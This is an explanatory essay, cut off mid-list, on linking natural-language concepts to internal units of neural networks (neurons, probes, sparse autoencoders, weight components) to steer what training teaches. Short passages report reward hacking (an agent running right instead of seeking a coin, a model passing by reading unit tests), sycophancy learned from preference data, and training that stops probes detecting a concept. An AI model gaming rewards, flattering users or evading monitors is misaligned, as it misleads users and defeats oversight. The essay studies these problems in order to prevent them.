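# Linking natural-language concepts to internal units of neural networks to control what training teaches

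## The problem and the three steps of the proposed solution

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Developers choose the examples and a measure of success, but they do not set the weights directly. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside these networks, has produced methods for finding parts that respond to something recognisable, such as a language, a tone or a kind of request. Some researchers now want to use these parts during training. A developer would name a concept in ordinary words, look up the parts of the network that represent it, and promote or prevent the learning of that concept while the network learns everything else from the data as usual.

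Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, calls this aim "intentional design". Its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* is one of the fullest statements of the aim. The changes intentional design would make are easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has to score written answers to arithmetic problems, where a high score means the answer is worth imitating. It receives two numbers about each answer. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the arithmetic is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the answer is in pirate speech ("Arr, that be twelve, matey") and 0 if it is in plain English.

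The network has a layer of two neurons between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the products. Its activation is the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The weights are set so that one neuron's activation, $h_1$, equals $x_1$ and the other's, $h_2$, equals $x_2$. The output is then $s = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ both start at 0.

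Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. Every example in this training set is a correct answer in pirate speech, with a desired score of 1. The network outputs 0, so the loss $(1-s)^2$ is 1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight rises. It is $-2(1-s)h_1 = -2$ for $v_1$ and $-2(1-s)h_2 = -2$ for $v_2$. (In larger networks, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working backward through the layers.) Gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.25, both weights rise to 0.5, the score becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0, so the weights stop changing.

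Yet the network has not learned what the developer meant. A right answer in plain English now scores 0.5, and so does a wrong answer in pirate speech. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 brings the loss to zero, including (1, 0), which favours only correct arithmetic, and (0, 1), which favours only pirate speech. The loss therefore gives no reason to prefer one pair to another. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, makes the same point about networks in general. Backpropagation pushes only in directions that locally reduce the error, so training has no basis for choosing between two features that reduce it equally well. This is called underspecification.

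Large language models work on the same principle with billions of weights. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every possible next token. Most are transformers, in which each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through all the layers. This vector is called the residual stream. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, a newsletter essay, explains that every layer reads this vector and adds its own contribution to it. Attention layers move information from one position to another, while MLP layers, which are groups of neurons much like the two above, work on each position separately.

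Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe an MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. This vector is a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving along it may or may not correspond to something meaningful, such as "more pirate speech". The answer was known for the toy network because it came with labels, which a real model lacks. A real model's activations encode its internal state, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that people cannot interpret the raw numbers.

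### What the usual training methods optimise

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then shapes its behavior, mostly by one of three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers. It follows the standard recipe that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets out, in which a developer fits a model to pairs of inputs and outputs by minimising a task loss. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the loss is

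$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Gradient descent raises the probability of the whole answer, "matey" along with "twelve". In fact "matey" may get the larger push, because the slope is steeper for tokens that the model had thought unlikely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Ai2, the research institute behind the open Olmo models, calls preference training a key step in developing language models. The DPO loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains measured from the starting model. Training can therefore lower the loss by reinforcing any feature that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including agreement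 with the rater if raters happened to prefer it.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a reward function gives each one a number. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire paper, write the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

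$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose two correct answers, one plain and one in pirate speech, are equally likely at the start, but the reward function scores the pirate answer one point higher for no good reason. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal model produces the pirate answer $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often as the plain one.

Bhalla and colleagues then treat a reward that reflects several properties as a sum of scores, one for each concept. These concepts might include helpfulness, accuracy, and perhaps some property that merely tends to accompany good answers. Each score shifts the final model towards its own concept, including concepts that nobody meant to reward. A clean split requires the concepts to be statistically independent, which arithmetic and pirate speech in the running example are not. The split is still useful for understanding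 how a single reward can teach a model several things.

### One text, many lessons

Goodfire's essay gives the example of a developer who wants to improve a model's arithmetic using texts that work through basic problems in pirate speech. In this example, training on the texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it always talk like a pirate. The texts carry other signals too, including how often certain words occur, which strings to memorise verbatim, and which ideas happen to appear together. Goodfire describes current learning as "all-or-nothing", meaning that a developer must either train on a text and accept every change it brings or leave the text out.

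The obvious solution is to fix the data. In the toy network, adding one correct answer in plain English with a desired score of 1 would be enough, because the only weights that fit all the examples would then be (1, 0). Goodfire concedes that the data could be fixed in the real case too. A developer could write arithmetic solutions without the pirate speech, or pair pirate and plain solutions to the same problem and run DPO on them.

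But this works only for a lesson that somebody has noticed, and for which counterexamples exist or are easy to make. Noticing such lessons is hard enough to have its own research field, training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) motivate their work in this field by the need to find the data that causes unintended behaviours in particular. Some lessons also come from no single example. Fel and colleagues mention sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which can emerge from the overall pattern of a preference dataset. In reinforcement learning, much of the relevant text does not exist until the model writes it, so a developer cannot read it beforehand.

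A different difficulty with improving the reward is that two behaviours can earn the same reward during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which during training looked the same as seeking the coin and earned the same reward. Fel and colleagues give a programming example, in which a model that solves the task and one that passes by reading the unit tests may get identical rewards.

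For written reasoning, *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls the problem "textual reward aliasing". Different internal processes can produce indistinguishable text, and a reward computed from the text must then treat them alike. Outputs can still reveal the reason for a behavior if the developer has the right test inputs. For example, the two agents immediately behave differently if the coin is moved to the left. Access to the inside of a network would matter most where such inputs are missing. There it would let the developer influence why an answer is right as well as whether it is, which neither the data nor the reward makes possible.

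### Find, describe, act

In the toy network that kind of control takes one line. Add a penalty on the weight that connects the pirate neuron to the output, so that the total loss becomes $(1 - v_1 - v_2)^2 + \lambda v_2^2$ for some positive $\lambda$. Now only (1, 0) brings the loss to zero, and it does so without any new data. Fel and colleagues state the general form. Let $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ be the ordinary loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\omega(\theta)$ measure, from the model's internals, how badly it violates a rule about some concept. Training then minimises

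$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta),$$

and the added term selects among solutions that the ordinary loss cannot tell apart.

The penalty was easy to write only because the developer already knew which neuron represented pirate speech. With a real model, the developer has to find this out, and the proposal gives three steps for doing so.

1. Find units. A unit is any part of the network that one can identify and then read or change by itself: a neuron, a direction, a group of directions, a set of weights. It need not be a neuron, and often had better not be. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Other tools, chiefly sparse autoencoders and probes, look for directions that carry one meaning each.
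2. Describe them. Each unit gets a short description in ordinary language of what it responds to or what it causes, usually from another language model. A request such as "stop talking like a pirate" can then lead to particular units by way of their descriptions.
3. Act on learning. The developer changes the training so that it strengthens those units' concept, weakens it or leaves it alone. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish four places to do this: the data, the prompt that accompanies an example, the activations and the reward.

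An error in one step carries over to the next. If the description of a unit is wrong, the developer will suppress something other than pirate speech, and the training loss may not show the mistake. Even if the first two steps succeed, the third step, acting, can still fail. Goodfire warns that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns another way to express what the data imply.

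Goodfire's essay argues that without the first step, identifying semantic units, natural language has nothing inside the model to connect to and so cannot be used to promote or prevent learning. Read literally, this is too strong, because a developer can already add "answer like a patterned persona" style instructions such as "answer like a pirate" to the prompts during training and remove them afterwards. The prompt then accounts for the style, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change. Bhalla and colleagues include this method, inoculation prompting, among their four, and it works on a concept named in words without locating any unit. It does seem right that, without identified units, developers can use words to influence learning only from outside the model, through data, prompts and rewards, and cannot see what a given text is about to change in the model and choose among those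 changes.

Choosing from the list is central to intentional design. Goodfire wants to inspect what each training example would teach and then choose what to keep, instead of repeatedly training a model, evaluating it and adjusting the set-up. The essay places this approach between the extremes of accepting any program that produces the desired outputs and writing the program by hand. In the most ambitious version, a language model given a written constitution would monitor the learning on every input and decide what the trained model should generalise from it. This version is still a proposal, and Goodfire describes its current techniques as shaping relatively simple behaviours.

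An instruction to prevent a concept also needs to be more precise than it may seem. Fel and colleagues distinguish between expressing a concept, where it is present in the model's outputs or activations, and relying on it, where the model's decision depends on it. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender internally, provided its score does not depend on gender. By contrast, a model that refuses harmful requests has to rely on recognising harm to avoid producing it. The arithmetic developer presumably wants a model that stops using pirate speech unasked but still understands it and can write it when a user asks, so a method that removed everything related to pirates from the network would remove too much.

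Booth (2026), in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*, reported for TIME on a technique meant to discourage cheating by changing how models are trained. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the technique could be a breakthrough, but that its practical use would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns.

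### Changing what a model learns, and steering a finished one

Units with a known meaning were useful before anyone proposed training with them. In earlier work on Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, Goodfire used such units to steer the model's behaviour after training. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing. Subtracting the pirate direction at every token should make a model with the pirate habit write more plainly. But steering does not change the weights, so the habit returns when the subtraction stops. Booth notes that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. These can catch a bad answer, but they also leave the model's tendency to produce it in place.

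Control of learning intervenes earlier, during training, and produces different weights. If it succeeds, the model needs no correction when people use it, because the pirate habit never formed. Mistakes are harder to undo than with steering, because reversing a badly chosen training intervention means training again, whereas one can switch off a badly chosen steering direction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with two of Goodfire's founders, presents the approach as a complement to the older programme of reverse-engineering models after training.

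The two kinds of control can use the same tools, but they differ in when the tool operates and whether the weights change in response. A developer can add a direction to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. A probe can monitor a finished model, or it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, which the company calls its first concrete demonstration of the essay's vision. Using a probe in training carries a risk that monitoring a finished model does not, because training may change how the model represents the concept so that the probe no longer detects it. Researchers disagree about how far that risk should rule out the practice.

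## Finding units that carry a meaning

In a language model, unlike the toy network, somebody has to search for the part that represents pirate speech. That part could be a single neuron, a direction computed from labelled examples, a sparse autoencoder feature, a cluster of features, or a component of the weights. A direction computed from labelled examples comes with a name, but researchers can compute one only for a concept that somebody thought to label. The other methods need no labels, but they produce long lists of units whose meanings somebody still has to work out.

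### Single neurons and superposition

Neurons are the easiest units to examine. A researcher runs the model on a large amount of text, records every neuron's activation at every token, and collects the passages on which each neuron was most active. This takes no labels and no extra training. If the passages have something in common, the neuron has a plausible meaning. Often they don't, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic, for example, described a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text.

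The usual explanation is superposition. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, put it in one sentence: a language model represents more features than it has directions, so it must store them on top of one another. A small case shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and has to store three concepts: pirate speech, arithmetic and French. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

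$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The table gives the two neurons' values and the activation's projection on each direction.

| Concepts in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Pirate direction | Arithmetic direction | French direction |
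|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Arithmetic | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Pirate speech and arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Neuron 1 changes for all three concepts and neuron 2 for two of them, so neither can be named after a single concept. The projections are much easier to interpret because, when one concept is present, only its direction gives a positive number. Setting the negative numbers to zero isolates that concept.

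In this arrangement, when two concepts occur together, their readings fall to half. When all three occur together, the directions cancel out and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works only for concepts that seldom occur together. It also complicates interventions, because adding $d_1$ to the activation lowers the readings for arithmetic and French by 0.5 each.

Still, researchers may have dismissed neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right verb form after a subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost perfectly, no more than the number of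 SAE features required.

Two choices made neurons look worse in earlier comparisons. Researchers measured the output of the whole MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, and this alone made the necessary set of units about 100 times larger. They also used a noisier estimate of each unit's effect.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these by hand into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

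These results show that a few neurons can account for one behaviour, but not that each neuron has only one meaning. For example, the automatic description of one neuron in the "say Austin" group is about words ending in "un". A developer who suppressed that neuron throughout training would presumably affect much more than whether the model says "Austin".

### Directions from labelled examples

If someone can supply examples, finding a direction takes little computation. The developer collects texts that have the concept ($y_i = 1$) and texts that lack it ($y_i = 0$), runs the model on all of them, and records one layer's activation $h_i$ for each. The difference-of-means vector is

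$$v = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of texts with and without the concept. The projection of a new activation on $v$ then says how strongly the concept is present.

The result depends heavily on the choice of examples. In the two-neuron layer, if the positive examples are plain pirate texts and the negative ones are an equal mix of arithmetic and French, the averages are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so $v$ is (1.5, 0), which points exactly along the pirate direction. But if all the positive examples are arithmetic in pirate speech, like the texts in Goodfire's example, and all the negative ones are French, $v$ is about (1, 1.73). This is halfway between the pirate and arithmetic directions, so a developer who removed it would damage both equally. Matched pairs avoid this problem, because subtracting plain arithmetic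 from arithmetic in pirate speech leaves only $d_1$.

A linear probe starts from the same labelled activations but fits a classifier to them. A logistic probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h_i + b)}},$$

and gradient descent chooses the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

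The two methods can disagree because activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. The difference of means, $v$, doesn't account for this variation, whereas the probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best probe direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$. This matches the direction of $v$ if the variance is equal in all directions, but usually doesn't otherwise. A probe may therefore detect a concept well even though adding its direction to the activations has little effect.

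Bhalla and colleagues treat three numbers as versions of the same quantity: the projection on a steering vector, the probe's score $w\cdot h+b$, and the activation of an SAE feature. Each can be used to estimate the log-odds that an answer expresses a concept, so a developer could subtract any of them from a reward to discourage that concept.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model relies on that information. Probes also need labels, which is a bigger problem for intentional design because some lessons in a dataset are ones nobody has thought of yet.

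### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs only activations from a large amount of ordinary text. It looks for a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild every activation using just a few at a time. Language-model researchers took up the idea in 2023, and it has since become the most common way to look for units without labels. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the encoder and decoder as

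$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $z$ lists the strengths of the features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. In the original version $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \alpha\sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. The second term has the side effect of shrinking the strengths of the features that are in use. The TopK variant avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero:

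$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2.$$

Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

One suitable autoencoder for the two-neuron layer has three features, and its encoder and decoder both use $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, with no offsets. A pirate text gives the activation (1, 0), from which the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5. It sets the negative numbers to zero, so the features are (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. Real dictionaries are much larger; for example, Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features in their main experiments on GPT-2.

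Liu and Deng distinguish a feature's encoder weights, which read from the residual stream and determine when the feature is active, from its decoder direction, which writes into the stream when it is. The two can have different meanings, and for learning control it is the decoder direction that changes the model's behaviour.

### Good reconstruction does not guarantee meaning

The SAE loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, so a dictionary could do well on both even if its features meant nothing to a person. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested to what extent this happens in models that process images. They used all 27 combinations of three SAE types, three image models and three image datasets.

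Scoring a feature began with dividing images into patches, which a captioning model described. A language model received the captions from five images that strongly activated the feature, along with the activations, and guessed the concept. Given only that guess and the captions of ten further images, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random, a language model then predicted the feature's activations on them. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

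All 27 configurations reconstructed well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The usual proxies for interpretability, such as sparsity and how little the dictionary's directions overlap, mostly did not correlate with the score or with each other.

The captions omit visual detail, so some of the low scores may be due to the captioner rather than the SAE. The human check also covered only 14 usable images, on which scores from the language model and from survey participants correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The experiment is better evidence that reconstruction quality is a poor indicator of meaning than it is for any particular level of interpretability.

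For language models, Liu and Deng instead used only the weights. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, which shows the tokens the feature promotes. A feature passed their test if its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and if it mainly affected a few tokens. On average, 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model. In most comparisons, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its top token far more than removing an equally strong feature that did not.

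The three quarters of features that fail are not necessarily meaningless. The researchers set the pass marks at the median of one layer, so the percentage depends on a convention. A feature for a concept such as sarcasm could fail because the concept has no particular tokens to promote. Some features may also have an effect that no description of a topic would capture, such as changing what the next layer attends to.

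### How a dictionary goes wrong

Even if a developer finds a feature that seems to mean "pirate speech", acting on it could still miss the concept in several ways.

First, the dictionary doesn't capture everything. For an activation that contains both pirate speech and arithmetic, the three-feature autoencoder computes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds a vector of half the right length, with a squared error of 0.25. Researchers often compute the error $e = h - \hat h$ and add it back to the reconstruction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this so that the model gives the same outputs with the SAEs inserted as without them. But editing features can't change any part of a concept that lies in $e$.

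In large models, the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing a single layer's activations with their reconstructions made the model predict text only as well as it would have after 10% of its pretraining.

A second problem is feature splitting, in which a growing dictionary can replace a broad feature with several narrow ones. A general pirate feature might split into features for pirate greetings, pirate insults and nautical nouns. Each fits its own texts better than the general feature would, so the loss falls. Bushnaq and colleagues note that at the extreme a dictionary could have one entry for every training example, which would be memorisation. If a developer suppresses only one of the narrow features,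 the others can still carry the concept.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature remains but has gaps. Suppose "matey" occurs only in pirate speech, and the activation on this word is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for pirate speech and one for the word. Using two features with strength 1 each adds $2\alpha$ to the sparsity term. A single combined feature with strength $\sqrt2$ rebuilds the same activation and adds only about $1.41\alpha$. Training therefore favours a "matey" feature that includes the pirate direction, and the general pirate feature does not activate on one of the most obvious pirate words. A description of the general feature based on the texts that activate it would not reveal this gap.

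The dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK dictionaries varied more than those trained with the older sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a definitive list of what the model uses.

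To see which features change between runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This doesn't conflict with the 30% figure, which came from a different model and dictionary size. Most features reappeared in almost every run or in almost none.

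The unstable features seem to matter less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their automatic descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable features still had structure, because together they spanned a similar space from run to run even though their individual directions differed. Two people can likewise describe the same tabletop using differently rotated axes. This suggests training several dictionaries, using the features that recur, and treating the unstable region as one block. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from recurring features, and after brief tuning it reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one.

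Finally, some concepts lie on a curved shape, called a manifold, rather than along a line. For example, a model might place the twelve months around a circle, with December next to January. No single direction can track the month, because the projection onto any line rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other, so months far apart in the year can get similar values.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which shares many authors with Goodfire's *Anatomy of Post-Training*, reports many such shapes in a pretrained language model. An SAE can still represent one by "tiling" it, with each feature covering a stretch of the curve. In practice, the SAEs tiled unevenly, dividing some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant features.

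### Clusters of features

Splitting, unstable features and curved concepts are all reasons to use a group of features as the unit. To form groups, one measures how similar the features in a finished dictionary are, for example by comparing their directions or counting how often they are active together, and puts similar ones together. This requires no labels, although someone still has to describe each group. The method in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds such groups without supervision, including some for curved shapes that the researchers could also locate with labelled data.

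Neurons can form groups too, but Arora and colleagues sorted theirs by hand and name better clustering as something the field still needs.

Ablating a group means removing the whole space that its directions span. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this space, the new activation is

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h.$$

Ablating the whole space that a cluster spans prevents one narrow pirate feature from taking over from another, but it also removes anything else the model stores in that space. In the two-neuron layer, any two of the three directions span the entire plane, so ablating a cluster of pirate speech and arithmetic would erase French as well. The damage is usually less complete in a real model, which has far more dimensions, but the risk grows with the size of the cluster.

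### Features that interfere less

Instead of accepting the overlap between features, one can train it away. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, show that when someone changes feature $j$ by an amount $\delta$, the unintended part of the effect has an upper bound that grows with

$$\delta^2\sum_{k\neq j}\langle f_k, f_j\rangle^2,$$

where $f_j$ and $f_k$ are feature directions of length 1. For the three directions at 120 degrees and $\delta=1$ the expression equals 0.5. No arrangement of three directions in a plane has a lower average, but high-dimensional spaces are much roomier. With 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, a typical cosine could in principle be as small as 0.02, where the toy layer's is 0.5 in size.

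Miller and colleagues added a penalty on overlapping directions to the loss of a TopK SAE with 65,536 features. They inserted this SAE after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, froze its decoder, and fine-tuned the model on math problems with the SAE in place. They then located 12 features for men's first names. In each of 30 word problems, they swapped each name's feature for each of the other 11, giving 3,960 tests. Ideally, the new name would appear in the solution and nothing else would change.

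The new name appeared 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. In another example, the researchers replaced the "Mike" feature with one for words beginning "aqua", and the model solved the problem with Aquaman as its hero.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. With the strongest penalty, the edited solutions shared slightly more wording with the originals (a score of 0.773, up from 0.763), but two milder penalties lowered the score to 0.746 and 0.730. The test was also fairly easy, because the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on the main character's name. The method also changes the model to suit the dictionary, so it makes the model use better units more than it finds existing ones.

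### Components of the weights

Researchers read all the units described so far, including neurons, from activations. But training changes weights, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the argument that if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, it's natural to look for them there. This approach, called parameter decomposition, takes a trained model and unlabelled text and produces a set of components that add up to the model's weights. The model needs only a few of these components for any given text.

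After training, the toy network from the previous section had output weights (0.5, 0.5). These split into (0.5, 0), which scores arithmetic, and (0, 0.5), which scores pirate speech. On a correct answer in plain English, the pirate neuron outputs zero, so deleting the second component would not change the score. On a pirate answer, both components affect the score. Permanently deleting the second component would leave a network that scores only arithmetic, which is what the developer wanted.

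Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, which made it impractical for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece computes $U_c(V_c\cdot h)$, which is $U_c$ scaled by how far the activation $h$ points along $V_c$. A second network learns to predict how important each piece is for the current token, on a scale from 0 to 1.

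*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, most of whose core contributors work at Goodfire, presents the latest version. Its training has the following steps.

1. The second network gives each piece an importance $g_c$, and the loss pushes these values down so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1. It may thus weaken or delete a piece with importance 0, but has to leave a piece with importance 1 intact.
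3. It compares the model's output with the original output and penalises the difference. It chooses some of the multipliers at random and others by an adversarial search for the combination that does the most damage.
4. Further penalties discourage pieces that many different texts need, and keep the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

The second and third steps discourage feature splitting. If the method divided a pirate mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important on each text, the random multipliers would often leave the other copies switched on, and together they would spoil the output.

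To test this, the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation, used nearly all their available features at both sizes tested.

The main experiment decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Many had recognisable roles. For example, one was active on words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another on the word "it". The researchers also tested whether a language model could pick out the odd text from a set that otherwise activated the same unit. The pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features on this test once the researchers ignored low importance values.

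The decomposition is still far from exact. The full set of pieces predicts text almost as well as the original model, but keeping only the pieces marked as important gives predictions no better than the model made 8% to 12% of the way through pretraining. The adversarial guarantee is also limited. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the outputs moderately, and after 160 steps they bore little relation to the original. Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated functions.

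*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, a related method that may be a more direct way to control what a model learns. It looks for a small set of directions in weight space that can reconstruct the gradients of individual examples. Training moves the weights along similar gradients, so these directions might show what training on an example would change.

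Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the part of their small model that predicts emotions, showing that pieces of weights can support a deliberate edit. An 8-billion-parameter model like those in the Llama experiments is more than 100 times larger than theirs.

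## Writing descriptions of units and testing them

The features in a dictionary have no descriptions at first, so a researcher cannot look up a concept such as pirate speech until someone has described the matching feature. A dictionary can have 131,000 features, which is too many to label by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions.

A description can state what makes a unit fire (that is, what raises its activation above zero or some other threshold) or what the unit does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these two facts suggest a feature for things like trade wars and bidding wars, a description that a developer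 would not have reached from either fact alone.

### From labelled images to simulated neurons

Researchers first automated this work for vision models. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses images in which people have marked and named the regions. For each neuron, it finds the pixels where the neuron is strongly active and compares them with the regions for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest IoU, so its name can only come from the existing label set.

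MILAN, a 2022 method from Hernandez and colleagues, gets around this by generating captions. It takes the image regions $E$ that activate a neuron most and looks for the caption $d$ with the highest mutual information, which it scores as

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d).$$

The second term penalises captions that are likely for image regions in general. Suppose "an animal" has a probability of 0.3 for these regions and 0.1 for image regions in general, while "dogs' faces" has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01. "An animal" is the more likely caption for these regions, but it scores $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, while "dogs' faces" scores $\log 20 \approx 3.0$.

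In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied automatic description to the neurons of GPT-2, a small language model. They also added a test that needs no human raters:

1. GPT-4 receives passages on which a neuron was highly active, along with the activation at each token, and writes a description.
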